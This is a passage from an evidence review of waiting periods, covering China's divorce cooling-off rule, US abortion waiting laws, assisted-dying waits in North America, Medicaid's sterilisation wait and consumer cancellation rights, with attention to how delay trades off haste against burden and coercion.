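The most serious worry is about victims of domestic violence. A victim may have spent months getting an abusive spouse to agree to a divorce. Under China's rule, the abuser can agree on the first day and withdraw on the twenty-ninth, perhaps after using the month to threaten the victim or demand money. The annual totals would include one fewer divorce, just as if the couple had reconciled.

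Zhang and Zhang, in *The divorce cooling-off period in China*, found that the rule had reduced registered divorces but that people occasionally misused it to delay a divorce. They thought it could do more to deter rash divorces, and that it restricted people's freedom to divorce too much. Zheng and colleagues cite a Chinese legal scholar, Zhou (2022), who argued that the rules do too little about the risk of violence. None of this shows how many people the wait has harmed. Chen Yaya, a gender researcher in Shanghai, called in 2021 for studies of the rule's effects on women.

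South Korea's law lets judges shorten or waive the wait in cases of domestic violence and other emergencies. In China, a victim can avoid both the wait and the need for the abuser's consent by suing for divorce, but must then go through a court case. The South Korean approach is safer, provided judges decide quickly. It also loses little of the waiting period's benefit, since Wie and Kim found that couples with conclusive reasons to divorce did not change their minds.

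Wong (2021), in *Can’t Wait Any Longer?*, studied American states that had shortened divorce waiting periods of a year or more. When the wait came down to eighteen months or less, older people became more likely to remarry and younger people less likely. Wong argued that long waits may preserve some marriages but leave older women worse off, because they often rely on remarriage to recover from the poverty that divorce can cause.

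Since April 2022, couples in England and Wales have had to wait 20 weeks between starting divorce proceedings and applying for the first of two court orders. One spouse can apply alone and carry the case through, and the other cannot stop it, whereas a spouse in China can. The effect of the 20 weeks is hard to isolate because the same reform ended the need to prove fault or years of separation, which made divorce much easier for some couples while the wait made it slower for others.

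## What do abortion waiting periods show about delaying considered decisions?

Abortion waiting periods change few minds, because most women have decided before the wait begins. In the United States, laws that only make women wait have had little effect on the number of abortions. Laws that also require a second trip to the clinic have cut that number by roughly a tenth, apparently by making abortions harder to get.

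### The arguments on each side

Abortion waiting period laws require a clinic to give a woman certain information, usually about the procedure, the development of the fetus and the help available if she continues the pregnancy. She must then wait, usually for 24 hours, before having the abortion.

Supporters argue that abortion is irreversible, and that a woman deserves time to weigh facts she may first hear at the clinic. A day or two is short compared with the years she will live with the result. The timing also makes sense, because the wait begins after she has learned about her options. In the experiments by Imas and colleagues, waiting made people choose more patiently only when they had already seen their options. The Supreme Court accepted the argument for reflection when it upheld Pennsylvania's 24-hour wait in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992).

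Opponents reply that women have usually been thinking about the decision for days or weeks already, while finding a clinic and raising the money. *Cooling off or Burdened* (Myers, 2021) cites surveys in which about 90 percent of women were confident of their decision when they first contacted a clinic. Doctors must obtain informed consent anyway, and few other procedures carry a legal wait. One that does is sterilisation paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

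Delay can also harm women seeking abortions more than it harms most gun buyers, who can collect the same gun three days later. Abortion becomes more expensive and riskier as a pregnancy advances, and eventually no nearby clinic will perform it. A federal judge who blocked Tennessee's waiting period in 2020 called the idea that women must calm down first "highly insulting and paternalistic".

### One trip or two

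Some states let clinics give the required information by phone, post or internet, so a woman travels only once. Others require a meeting in person, which means two trips. In 2018, fifteen states had one-trip waits and eleven had two-trip waits. Myers used this difference to separate the effect of waiting from the effect of travelling, in a difference-in-differences analysis of abortions from 1992 to 2018 and births to 2019.

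| Outcome | One-trip wait | Two-trip wait |
|---|---|---|
| Abortions among state residents | +0.7% | −8.9% |
| Share of abortions in the second trimester | −1.4% | +19.1% |
| Births | +0.5% | +1.5% |

Waiting periods that require only one trip also seem to have reduced abortions slightly in their first two years, but most or all of that effect later disappeared. This suggests that a day's reflection doesn't change many minds.

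The rise in births roughly matches the fall in abortions. In an average year, 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 had 13.7 abortions and 64.5 births, so an 8.9 percent fall in abortions means 1.2 fewer, and a 1.5 percent rise in births means about one more. Births therefore seem to account for most of the fall in abortions, although some women may have used more contraception or ended a pregnancy outside a clinic. The birth data do not show why the abortions didn't happen, because a woman who changed her mind and a woman who could not get to the clinic again would both appear as one more birth.

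The main results look more precise than they should for data from about fifty states. A second version of the analysis, with wider margins of error, estimated that two-trip waits reduced abortions by about 10 percent, with a range of 5 to 14 percent. For one-trip waits, the range was from a 3 percent fall to a 4 percent rise. One-trip waits could therefore have prevented a small share of abortions, but probably less than 5 percent.

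The fall in abortions under two-trip waits also appeared whichever other factors Myers adjusted for. The estimated delay is less certain because it depends on the adjustments. With none, two-trip waits were associated with a 1 percent lower share of second-trimester abortions. This became a 6 percent rise when Myers adjusted for the make-up of the population, and a 19 percent rise only when Myers also adjusted for the economy and other policies. The births estimate is sensitive too, since births rose by 3 percent under both kinds of wait without adjustments.

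### Who could not make the second trip

The best evidence that the second trip was a burden is that two-trip waits raised births most where clinics were farthest away. Myers divided counties into four equal groups by distance from an abortion clinic and estimated how these waits affected births to women under 30. The estimated increase was 2.3 percent in the nearest group, 2.8 percent in the second, 4.9 percent in the third and 7.8 percent in the most distant. Distance made little difference to the effect of one-trip waits. A long drive should not make a feeling fade faster or make counselling more persuasive.

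Money seems to have mattered too. Two-trip waits raised births to young women by 4.5 percent in the poorest counties and 1.6 percent in the least poor. Myers argued that if the waits had led women to reconsider, births would have risen more where the economy was strong, because people tend to have more children when times are good. Among women over 30, however, economic conditions made no clear difference.

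The effect on births was also larger among women in their twenties than among women in their thirties. Births rose by 1.1 percent among white women, 2.7 percent among Black women and 4.4 percent among Hispanic women. Some of these differences may arise only because groups differ in how many abortions they have relative to births. Suppose a law stops a tenth of abortions in two groups that each have 100 births a year. If one group has 10 abortions and the other has 40, births rise by 1 percent in the first and 4 percent in the second. This could exaggerate the differences by age, race and poverty. It probably does not explain the pattern by distance, because women who live far from a clinic tend to have fewer abortions.

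Besides adding travel, a two-trip rule means that women hear the information in person, which might change more minds than a recording, and they may wait longer because they need two appointments. Neither difference would explain why distance matters so much, but births rose even in the counties nearest to clinics. Some women there may have changed their minds, or missing work and finding childcare twice may have been enough to stop them from getting an abortion.

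Myers also tried to separate the effects of longer and shorter waits. One-trip waits of more than 24 hours reduced abortions by 5.6 percent, two-trip waits of up to 24 hours by 8.1 percent, and longer two-trip waits by 13.0 percent. The 5.6 percent estimate is the study's best evidence that time alone has an effect. However, it comes from a few years of data on Alabama, North Carolina and Oklahoma, and the matching estimate for births was implausibly large.

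A woman may travel farther for an abortion to avoid a second trip. One woman interviewed for *Spatial dimensions of telemedicine and abortion access* said she had driven five hours from Idaho to Salt Lake City, although there was a clinic two hours away in Idaho. Utah had a 72-hour wait but let her complete the information visit remotely, while Idaho would have required more appointments in person.

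### Mississippi, Arkansas and Tennessee

In 1992, Mississippi began enforcing a 24-hour wait that required two trips. Joyce, Henshaw and colleagues (2009) reviewed the studies that followed in *The Impact of State Mandatory Counseling and Waiting Period Laws on Abortion*. Althaus and Henshaw found that clinics in the state performed 22 percent fewer abortions than expected, partly because 17 percent more residents went to Tennessee or Alabama and 30 percent fewer women came from other states. Allowing for this travel, the law stopped about 11 to 13 percent of women who would otherwise have had an abortion.

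That was a before-and-after comparison, so it could not rule out a decline that had already begun. A second team compared Mississippi with Georgia and South Carolina, which had no wait at the time. Abortions among residents fell by 16 percent in Mississippi, 5 percent in South Carolina and 3 percent in Georgia. After estimating how many Mississippi women had gone to Louisiana for abortions, the team estimated that the law reduced abortions by about 10 percent.

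Another study compared Mississippi women whose nearest clinic was in the state with those who lived closer to a clinic across the border. The law was likely to affect the in-state group more. In that group, the share of abortions in the second trimester rose by 45 percent relative to the other group, and the average abortion took place four days later. South Carolina's one-hour wait, which a woman could complete in a single visit, had no effect on when teenagers had abortions or whether they left the state. Hearing the required information seems to have deterred few of them.

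In a national study with different results, Bitler and Zavodny found that waits did not reduce abortions overall but raised the rate of second-trimester abortions by 41 percent. Joyce and colleagues thought that rise was too large to be plausible. Most of the laws in the study required only one trip to the clinic, and only 3 percent of its observations came from states and years with a wait in force.

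A more recent case is Arkansas, which in April 2015 lengthened its wait from 24 to 48 hours and began requiring in-person counselling. Residents lived an average of 77 miles from a clinic, and only one clinic in the state offered surgical abortions. Altındağ and Joyce (2022), in *Another Day, Another Visit*, used regression discontinuity to look for a sudden break in the monthly figures. They fitted one trend to the months before the law and another to the months after, then measured the gap between the two at the date the law began.

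Abortions in Arkansas fell by 17 percent, and abortions among its residents fell by 13 percent. There was no abrupt fall in Arizona, Iowa or Minnesota, where the rules had not changed. A gradual change, such as better contraception, would not produce an abrupt fall. Few more residents seem to have gone to nearby states instead, as the number who had abortions in Louisiana, Oklahoma or Tennessee rose from 671 in 2014 to 685 in 2016. But the method measures the immediate effect, so it provides little evidence about later years, and it cannot separate the effect of the second trip from that of the extra 24 hours.

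The fall was largest among unmarried women with children, who would have had to arrange childcare twice. It was also large among women who had some education beyond high school, which fits the burden explanation less well. In Mississippi, the fall had been larger among women who had not finished high school.

Among Arkansas residents, abortions fell by 16 percent for white women and by about half as much for Black women. Myers's results for births seem to show the reverse, but both studies could be right. Black women in Arkansas had more than three times as many abortions per head as white women, so a smaller percentage fall still meant a larger drop in abortions per head.

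Tennessee introduced a two-trip, 48-hour wait a month after Arkansas changed its law. Lindo and Pineda-Torres (2019), in *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion*, found that the wait raised the share of abortions in the second trimester by 48 to 73 percent. The share rose from 6.7 percent in 2014 to about 11 percent in 2016. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each comparison state had passed the law instead, and no other state showed such a large rise.

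That percentage overstates the growth in later abortions, because their share of all abortions also rises when early abortions fall. Second-trimester abortions rose from 0.59 per 1,000 women in 2010–14 to 0.68 in 2015–17, while they became less common in the comparison states.

The effect on the total number of abortions is much less clear. The estimates imply a fall of 12 to 14 percent, but about a fifth of the states in the check showed changes at least that large, so the fall could be due to chance. It was also larger in 2015, when the law applied for only part of the year, than in 2016. A big clinic in Memphis had closed in 2014, and Altındağ and Joyce found that many of its patients had probably gone to Arkansas. Lindo and Pineda-Torres do not list Arkansas among the states that share records with Tennessee, so some of the missing abortions may have taken place there.

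Lindo and Pineda-Torres also estimated that the extra appointment required by the law could cost a woman up to $256 in fees, travel, and childcare or lost wages. If the delay meant she needed a later procedure at a more distant clinic, the total could exceed $900. Lindo had served as an expert witness in litigation over the law, but the research began after that work ended.

### How many women changed their minds?

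Statewide counts do not record what women were thinking when they decided not to return. Roberts, Turok and Belusa (2016), in *Utah's 72-Hour Waiting Period for Abortion*, came closer by surveying 500 women at the start of their information visit and interviewing them again three weeks later. Before any counselling, the women completed a questionnaire with statements such as "I feel sure about what to choose". Their average score was 15 on a scale from 0 (no doubt) to 100, where a score below 25 indicates little conflict about the decision.

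Of the 309 women the researchers reached again, 86 percent had had an abortion and 3 percent had miscarried or had not been pregnant. Another 2 percent were still seeking an abortion, and 8 percent no longer wanted one. One woman was still deciding, and another had passed her clinic's time limit because of the wait. The table shows what the women in the last three groups had wanted at the first visit.

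| Position at the first visit | Women | Share of all 309 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to have the baby | 11 | 4% |
| Preferred an abortion but had doubts | 9 | 3% |
| Preferred an abortion and had few doubts | 7 | 2% |

Most of the women who continued their pregnancies were therefore undecided or leaning towards having the baby before the wait began. In the published version, Roberts, Upadhyay and colleagues reported an average conflict score of 13.9 among women who went on to have an abortion and 28.5 among those who did not.

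The study had no comparison group, so it does not show how many of the 27 would have had an abortion without the wait. Roberts and colleagues cite research in which 2 to 7 percent of women at clinics with little or no wait did not go through with an abortion, some of them because they had miscarried. In Utah, 14 percent had not had an abortion after three weeks. The wait may explain some of the difference, but some of the Utah women had used the visit to explore their options, and a few were still trying to get an abortion. The researchers also lost touch with more than a third of the women, who may have chosen differently from those they could reach.

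Another Utah study gives a better idea of the effect of a longer wait, because women had to attend counselling in person under both the 24-hour and 72-hour rules. Milken Institute School of Public Health's *New in Women's Health Issues* (2016) reports that 80 percent of women returned for an abortion when the wait was 24 hours, and 77 percent returned in the year after it rose to 72. If the whole drop came from women changing their minds, the extra two days changed the minds of about one in 27 of those who would otherwise have returned. The true share is probably lower, because some women may have gone to another state or been unable to come back.

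These Utah figures are smaller than the declines in Mississippi and Arkansas partly because they include only women who reached the first appointment. They exclude anyone who gave up when the clinic explained the rules over the phone.

### Does waiting make women more certain?

Roberts, Belusa and Turok (2017), in *Do 72-Hour Waiting Periods and Two-Visit Requirements for Abortion Affect Women's Certainty*, asked the same Utah women how the wait had affected them. Seventy-four percent said it had not changed how certain they were, 17 percent said they had become more certain, and 8 percent less certain. The information visit had a larger effect. Twenty-nine percent said that it had only made them more certain, often because they had met the staff and learned what would happen.

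The wait made a third of the highly conflicted women less certain, compared with 4 percent of women who had few doubts. Of the 22 highly conflicted women whom the researchers reached again, ten were still pregnant. A wait can help such women, but they made up only 8 percent of the women at the first visit, so Utah's universal wait delayed about eleven other women for each highly conflicted one.

One weakness of these answers is that most of the women had already acted on their decision when they described the effect of the wait, and people may remember having been surer of a choice once they have made it. A national study avoided this problem by measuring certainty twice. It recruited 750 people who were searching online for abortion care and surveyed them again four weeks later, according to ANSIRH, a research group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The UCSF Bixby Center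 reports that those living in states with a wait or a two-visit rule were no more certain than people elsewhere. The same research group produced both this study and the Utah surveys, so confirmation by a different team would be useful.

The Utah women waited an average of eight days, much longer than the law required. Of those who waited more than 72 hours, 48 percent said the clinic had no earlier appointment and 6 percent said they wanted more time to think. The information visit cost an average of $44, and 6 percent of women had to tell someone about the abortion to get there. When Roberts and colleagues asked about the hardest part of waiting, the most common answer was wanting it to be over.

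### How defenders of the waits respond

Secular Pro-Life's *Utah’s 72-hour waiting period prevents abortions* draws the opposite conclusion from the same Utah data. It cites a woman who cancelled her abortion about two days after the information visit because she "couldn't do it". A 24-hour wait would have ended by then, and with no wait she might well have had the abortion on the first day.

Her case is a good example of what a hold should do. But she had also told the researchers that she had always opposed abortion and had found the decision hard from the start, so a clinic might have identified her doubts by asking. Roberts and colleagues recommend that clinics assess how certain each woman is and encourage those with doubts to come back another day. Defenders of mandatory waiting periods can answer that some women hide their doubts and some clinics may not look hard for them, and that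 a law that applies to everyone would cover these women too.

The deeper disagreement is about what the laws are for. Dennis Daugaard, then governor of South Dakota, described their goal as reducing abortion by encouraging women to consider alternatives. Someone who believes that abortion ends a human life may welcome every abortion that a wait prevents, whether the woman reconsidered or could not afford a second trip. But the Supreme Court in 1992 accepted the argument that a wait helps women make a considered choice, and it does not do that for a woman who still wants an abortion but cannot reach the clinic.

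### Where the laws stand now

The Supreme Court overturned both *Casey* and *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that had established a constitutional right to abortion, in June 2022. Arkansas, Mississippi and Tennessee then banned almost all abortions, so the waits that researchers studied most closely now affect very few women.

Elsewhere, some rules have become stricter and others looser. In July 2023, North Carolina began requiring women to attend counselling in person at the start of its 72-hour wait, so an abortion required two trips instead of one. The same law lowered the limit for most abortions from 20 weeks to 12, so the effect of the second trip will be hard to isolate.

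Michigan voters added abortion rights to their state constitution in 2022, and Ohio voters did the same in 2023. An Ohio judge suspended the state's 24-hour wait and two-visit rule in August 2024, and a Michigan judge struck down a 24-hour wait in May 2025. Both constitutions direct courts to ask whether a rule burdens patients and whether it protects their health. Evidence about the effects of waiting periods therefore matters far more in these cases than in challenges to gun laws.

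Some European countries have dropped their waits. France abolished its seven-day wait in 2016, and in 2022 it also abolished a two-day wait for women who had attended a counselling interview. The Netherlands ended its five-day minimum in January 2023 and left the timing to the woman and her doctor. The World Health Organization has recommended against mandatory waits since 2022. The French and Dutch repeals could show what happens when a longer wait ends, but each took effect nationwide on a single day, so researchers lack a comparison group, as they do for China's divorce rule.

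## Do waiting periods help in other irreversible medical decisions?

Waiting periods probably save few people from a hasty decision about assisted dying or sterilisation, and they stop some people who have made up their minds. A better argument is that they protect people against pressure from others. That benefit could be real but too rare to show up in the statistics.

### How long patients wait for an assisted death

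Assisted dying laws let some seriously ill people end their lives with medical help. In Oregon and California, patients must be terminally ill and take the drug themselves. In Canada, a doctor or nurse practitioner almost always gives the drug. Several places have shortened the waiting periods in their laws.

| Place | Original wait | Current wait |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 15 days between two spoken requests | The same, but since 2020 patients expected to die sooner are exempt |
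| California | 15 days between two spoken requests | 48 hours, since 2022 |
| Washington State | 15 days between two spoken requests | 7 days, under a 2023 law |
| Canada, death foreseeable | 10 days after a signed request | None, since 2021 |
| Canada, death not foreseeable | Not eligible under the 2016 law | 90 days from the start of the first assessment |

Canada's 90-day period before an assisted death is for review. Both practitioners must agree that the patient has seriously considered other ways to relieve the suffering, and if neither is an expert in the patient's condition, they must consult someone who is (Close, Downie and White, 2023, *Practitioners’ experiences with 2021 amendments to Canada’s medical assistance in dying law*).

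Lawmakers shortened the other waits mainly because patients were running out of time. KFF Health News' *Asking Never Hurts* reports that some California patients died during the 15-day wait and others became too weak or confused to sign the final form. Supporters of Washington's change described similar cases, according to Axios' *New Washington law makes medically assisted death easier to access* (2023). Civil Beat's *Too many people are dying while waiting for medical aid in dying* (2020) reports that in Hawaii, which then had a 20-day minimum, at least six people died in 2019 while waiting to qualify. The 27 patients who did have an assisted death that year waited an average of 34 days, so the legal minimum accounted for only part of the delay.

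### How many people change their minds?

The American state reports on assisted dying are a poor guide to the effects of waiting periods because they leave out people who died or changed their minds between their first and second requests. Oregon's figures start when a doctor writes a prescription, and California's cover only people who have already made both requests.

A study at Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health system, followed 379 patients who asked about assisted dying in the first year of California's End of Life Option Act. Of these, 176 were eligible, according to HealthDay's *Three quarters receiving End of Life Option Act drugs take them* (2017). Compassion & Choices, which campaigns for assisted dying, reports in *Participation in California End of Life Option Act Dips Slightly* that a third of those who asked died before completing the process, including 21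 percent during the 15-day wait.

Canada has the most complete record of what happens to requests for assisted dying. The table uses 2024 figures from Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025).

| Outcome | Death foreseeable | Death not foreseeable (90-day wait) |
|---|---|---|
| Had an assisted death | 15,767 (77%) | 732 (59%) |
| Found ineligible | 587 (3%) | 321 (26%) |
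| Died of another cause first | 3,643 (18%) | 64 (5%) |
| Withdrew the request | 402 (2%) | 116 (9%) |

Another 903 requests ended before anyone had assigned them to either group. Across all 22,535 requests, 692 people (3 percent) withdrew and 4,017 (18 percent) died before receiving an assisted death. Practitioners reported that 107 of those who died had lost the capacity to consent and had not arranged a waiver that would have let it go ahead.

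Withdrawals were almost five times as common in the group with the 90-day wait. The difference may not be due to the wait alone, because people in that group were not close to death and so had longer to reconsider and more treatments to try. Assessors also stopped nearly three times as many requests in that group as patients withdrew, so the review had a larger effect than the time to think.

The reasons people gave for withdrawing suggest that they did so because they had found an alternative or learned something new, more than because an emotion had passed. Forty-six percent had accepted another way to relieve their suffering, and 28 percent had learned more about assisted dying and decided against it. Some gave more than one reason. But the list of reasons did not include a change of mood, and a third of the answers were "other", so some people may still have withdrawn because an emotion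 had passed.

Sixty-eight people withdrew immediately before the procedure, when Canadian practitioners must normally offer a last chance to do so. This safeguard allows people who are still unsure to stop, and it requires no waiting period.

A death before the procedure does not always mean that the process was too slow. The largest group, 1,661 people, never chose a date, and half of them lived for 45 days or more after their request. Health Canada suggests that knowing the option was there may have been enough for some of them. Another 752 people clearly ran out of time and died before both assessments were finished, half of them within a week of their request. Most of that group would have died during a strict ten-day wait even if the assessments had been instant.

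Many American patients who are prescribed lethal drugs never take them. Of the 637 people who received prescriptions in Oregon in 2025, at least 100 died of other causes without taking the drug, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026). Patients can reconsider after receiving the prescription for as long as their illness allows, so the 15-day wait before it is not the only protection against haste.

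### What happened when the waits got shorter

In California, deaths from aid-in-dying drugs rose by 63 percent in the first year of the 48-hour wait, from 522 in 2021 to 853 in 2022, according to the California Department of Public Health's *California End of Life Option Act 2022 Data Report* (2023). They reached 1,235 in 2025. The shorter wait probably caused some of the first-year rise, because some people who got the drugs would have died during the longer wait. If 21 percent of Kaiser's 379 patients died during the wait, adding those roughly 80 people to the 176 found eligible would have raised the number eligible by about 45 percent.

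Something else must explain the rest of the increase, possibly two other changes in the same law. The law dropped the final form that some patients had been too ill to sign. It also required doctors who refuse to take part to record the patient's request and, if the patient asks, send that record to another doctor.

There is no clear sign that the shorter wait let through many people who later changed their minds. If it had, a larger share of patients might have left the drug unused. About 64 percent of people who received prescriptions before 2022 had died from taking the drug by the end of 2021. Of those who received one in 2022, 63 percent had taken it by the time of the state's report, and the figure for 2025 was the same, according to the California Department of Public Health's *California End of Life Option Act 2025 Data Report* (2026). This evidence is weak because a person who took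 the drug in a brief period of despair would also count as having used it, and because the state did not know, for about a fifth of each year's patients, whether they had taken it.

Patients who want more time can still take it. Roughly a fifth of Californians who made both requests in 2022 waited at least 15 days between them. Some may have wanted time to think, and others may have struggled to get an appointment, as many of the Utah women waiting for abortions did.

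Canada ended its ten-day wait in March 2021, with no obvious effect on the number of assisted deaths. Among people whose death was foreseeable, assisted deaths rose by 36 percent in 2020, 32 percent in 2021 and 29 percent in 2022. With growth this fast, a change of a few percent could go unnoticed. The old wait was also easier to avoid than California's, because practitioners could shorten it for patients about to die or lose capacity. Even so, if the wait had been preventing many assisted deaths, the number should have jumped once it ended.

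Close and colleagues interviewed 32 Canadian practitioners who assess patients for assisted dying or provide it, and concluded that the ten-day wait had been one of the old law's main problems. The practitioners had handled a median of about 112 cases each and had seen how waiting affected patients, but they volunteered for the study, and people who oppose assisted dying would be unlikely to do this work.

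Oregon kept its 15-day waiting period but now waives it more often. The share of patients with an exemption rose from 20 percent in 2020 to 29 percent in 2024, according to Oregon Right to Life, which opposes assisted dying and sees the trend as weakening the law's protections. The share reached 30 percent in 2025. Doctors may be applying the exemption more loosely, or patients may be asking later in their illness. Counting how many exempt patients lived beyond the fifteenth day would help settle this.

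Among Oregonians who took the drug, the median time from first request to death fell from 39 days in 1998–2023 to 24 days in 2025. The typical patient may not be going through the process faster, though, because people who would once have died during the wait now appear in the figures with very short intervals, which lowers the median even if nobody else has changed.

### Why Medicaid has a 30-day wait for sterilisation

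The US waiting period for sterilisation began as a response to abuse. In 1973, a federally funded clinic in Montgomery, Alabama, sterilised two sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, aged 14 and 12. Their mother, who could not read, had marked the consent form with an X. In *Relf v. Weinberger* (1974), a federal judge found that poor people had agreed to sterilisation under threat of losing welfare benefits. Women of Mexican origin in Los Angeles later testified that hospital staff had pushed them to sign consent forms during labour.

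Federal rules issued in 1978 require at least 30 days between signing the consent form and being sterilized when Medicaid pays. The wait drops to 72 hours for a premature birth or emergency abdominal surgery, and the consent expires after 180 days. The rules also set a minimum age of 21 and forbid staff to take consent during labour. Women with private insurance do not face the federal wait, so critics argue that a rule meant to protect poor women now denies them a choice that richer women have.

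Sterilisation is often simplest just after a birth, when the woman is already in hospital, but Medicaid will not pay for it then if she signed the form too late. Thurman and Janecek (2010), in *One-Year Follow-up of Women With Unfulfilled Postpartum Sterilization Requests*, found that about 31 percent of women who asked for sterilisation after giving birth did not get it. Nearly 47 percent of the women who did not get it were pregnant again within a year, compared with 22 percent of women who had not asked for the operation. Many of these pregnancies were probably unintended, but the wait did not cause all of them. Requests also go unfulfilled because no operating room is free, a complication makes surgery unsafe, or the woman changes her mind.

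Regret after sterilisation is common enough to take seriously. *Poststerilization Regret* (Hillis et al., 1999) found that about 20 percent of women who had the operation at 30 or younger expressed regret within 14 years, compared with 6 percent of older women. But a month's wait is poorly suited to preventing regret that may come years later, for example after a new relationship. Regret is also a poor measure of coercion, because women can regret an operation they chose freely, or later say they are content with one they were pressured into.

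### Protection from haste and protection from pressure

A waiting period alone can be enough for a hasty patient, who can change their mind and not make the second request. It does much less for someone under pressure. A relative who is pushing a dying patient to end their life will probably still be there on day 15, and an official who threatens to cut off a woman's benefits can repeat the threat for a month.

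A wait works against pressure in two situations. The first is when the pressure is confined to a particular moment, such as labour or a salesperson's visit. The Medicaid rule fits the Los Angeles cases well because a signature obtained in the delivery room no longer permits an operation that day. The second is when somebody uses the time to find out whether the person is being pressured, which depends on who is checking. In Oregon, the median patient in 2025 had known the prescribing doctor for only four weeks, down from nine in 1998–2023, which leaves the doctor less opportunity to notice trouble at home.

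Haste is easier to measure than pressure, because people who reconsider leave a record when they withdraw. The totals don't distinguish someone who goes ahead under pressure from any other patient. Canada does count the cases that assessors catch. In 2024, they found that 45 requests, about one in 500, were not voluntary or resulted from outside pressure. The true number could be much higher, since assessors may stop once a patient fails any one test, and they cannot count pressure they do not notice.

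If a waiting period had exposed another 45 cases of coercion, Canada would have had about 0.3 percent fewer assisted deaths in a year when the total rose by 6.9 percent. A comparison of annual totals could not detect so small a difference, so the waiting period would seem to have had no effect even if it had prevented all of those coerced deaths.

The Canadian figures give some support to a longer review for people who are not dying. Assessors identified pressure or a lack of free choice in 0.7 percent of those people's requests, compared with 0.1 percent of requests where death was foreseeable. The 0.7 percent figure is based on only nine cases, but people who are not dying also lose less by waiting, because few of them die during the wait.

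Other people can also press a patient not to go ahead. Fifty-five of the Canadians who withdrew did so at least partly because family, religious leaders or others important to them did not support the decision. A wait also gives those people more time to influence the patient, whether through good advice or bullying.

For people close to death, the trade-off is much harder. If a 15-day wait makes one patient in five lose the chance of an assisted death, and one request in 500 is coerced, then about 100 patients lose that chance for every coerced request, even if the wait catches every case of coercion. Defenders can reply that undetected pressure may be far more common, and that helping to end the life of someone who didn't freely choose it is much worse than making a willing patient die naturally. Oregon's exemption prevents many of these losses, but the patients it exempts are often the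 weakest and most dependent on others.

The difficulty of detecting rare coercion does not justify any particular length of wait, since the same argument would support 150 days as well as 15. Recording when and how each case of pressure came to light would provide better evidence. If nearly all cases emerge when a doctor first speaks to the patient alone, a wait adds little to a private interview. The extra days would help detect coercion if nurses or relatives tend to raise concerns a week later.

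## Do cancellation rights protect consumers?

Cancellation rights give consumers modest protection because few people use them. In the best-known survey, most American sellers said that 2 percent or fewer of their buyers cancel within three days. Delaying the sale seems to protect consumers more. In the UK, a two-day delay, combined with a rule on what sellers must tell buyers, cut sales of one poor-value insurance product by about a fifth.

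### Where the rights apply

The American rules began as a defence against door-to-door salespeople, who could wear down householders too polite to make them leave. Sovern's *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014) traces the idea to a 1964 British law, which Michigan copied a year later. Since 1974 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has given people three days to cancel most purchases made at home. State laws add similar rights for gym memberships, dance lessons and other contracts.

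In 1968, Congress created another three-day cancellation window, for many loans secured on the borrower's home. The House of Representatives had voted for something closer to a waiting period, requiring lenders to disclose the loan details at least three days before the deal. House and Senate negotiators changed this to a right to cancel afterwards and gave no reason in their report.

In the European Union, people who buy online, by phone or by mail order have 14 days to withdraw. *Regulating Cancellation Rights with Consumer Experimentation* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Turlo, 2019) reports that many member states already had such rights when the EU harmonised them in June 2014. A later directive requires online sellers to provide a clearly labelled electronic withdrawal function from 19 June 2026. The function removes much of the effort of cancelling but does not change the 14-day period, so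 a jump in withdrawals after that date would suggest that the effort had deterred people from cancelling.

### How many people cancel?

In 2010, Sovern's research assistants phoned 1,875 American businesses that probably had to give customers three days to cancel. Two hundred agreed to answer questions, nearly all of them home improvement contractors, and 155 said they gave customers written notice of the right. Among those, 35 percent said no buyer ever cancelled in time, and another 29 percent said fewer than 1 percent of buyers did. Only 3 percent of the businesses reported that a tenth or more of their buyers cancelled.

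These are sellers' recollections, and nine in ten of the businesses refused to take part. The ones that agreed may be more honest than average and give their customers less reason to cancel. But older studies also found little use of cancellation rights. A 1981 survey for the FTC questioned more than 1,400 consumers, many of whom had recently bought something at home, at a sales party or at work. None had used the right to cancel. In a second survey that year, executives of direct-selling companies estimated that customers cancelled 0.3 percent of contracts within three days.

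Sellers who told buyers about the right, as well as putting it in writing, reported more cancellations.

| What sellers reported | Written notice only (51 sellers) | Written and spoken notice (106 sellers) |
|---|---|---|
| No buyer ever cancels | 53% | 27% |
| Fewer than 1% cancel, or none | 80% | 57% |

The second row is weaker evidence than it looks. Eleven sellers gave vague answers such as "very few", and Sovern counted them all as having cancellation rates of 1 to 5 percent. All eleven were in the group that told buyers about their right to cancel. If their true rates were below 1 percent, the 57 percent figure would rise to about 67 percent, and the gap between the groups could be due to chance. The first row does not depend on those answers, and its gap is too large to dismiss as chance.

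Sellers mostly chose whether to mention the right, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Still, some sellers clearly believed that mentioning it affected whether buyers cancelled. One said they avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation".

For a 2009 study in the Australian state of Victoria, Consumer Affairs Victoria commissioned 1,500 telephone interviews and estimated that about 8 percent of consumers had used a cancellation right in the previous two years. That is a share of people, while the American figures are shares of contracts, so use in Victoria may not be as much heavier as it seems. If the average Victorian had signed four contracts with a cancellation window in those two years, and nobody cancelled more than one, only 2 percent of the contracts would have been cancelled.

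### Why don't more people cancel?

The simplest explanation for why most buyers don't cancel is that they are happy with their purchases. In the 1981 consumer survey, 78 percent said they were very satisfied. This doesn't explain why some unhappy buyers also kept what they bought.

Some buyers in that survey discovered problems too late to cancel. About 82 percent received their goods after the three-day cancellation period had ended, and only seven people reported being dissatisfied before the product arrived. Sellers have good reason to delay delivery until the period ends, since they might otherwise have to collect used goods. A buyer still waiting for a vacuum cleaner can regret the price or the sales pitch but can't discover that the machine doesn't work. The European cancellation period avoids this problem for goods because it runs from delivery.

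American shoppers returned goods worth almost 9 percent of retail sales in 2012, far above the cancellation rates in Sovern's survey. The comparison is rough, because shop returns include unwanted gifts and some fraud, but the gap is consistent with people mostly changing their minds after handling the product.

Sovern also considers the endowment effect, people's tendency to value things more once they own them. In one experiment, researchers gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, and about nine in ten in each group refused to swap. This could explain why people keep a kitchen gadget they already have. It is less convincing for a contractor's customers, who have signed a contract for a porch that hasn't been built, although other experiments suggest that people can become attached to something they only expect to own.

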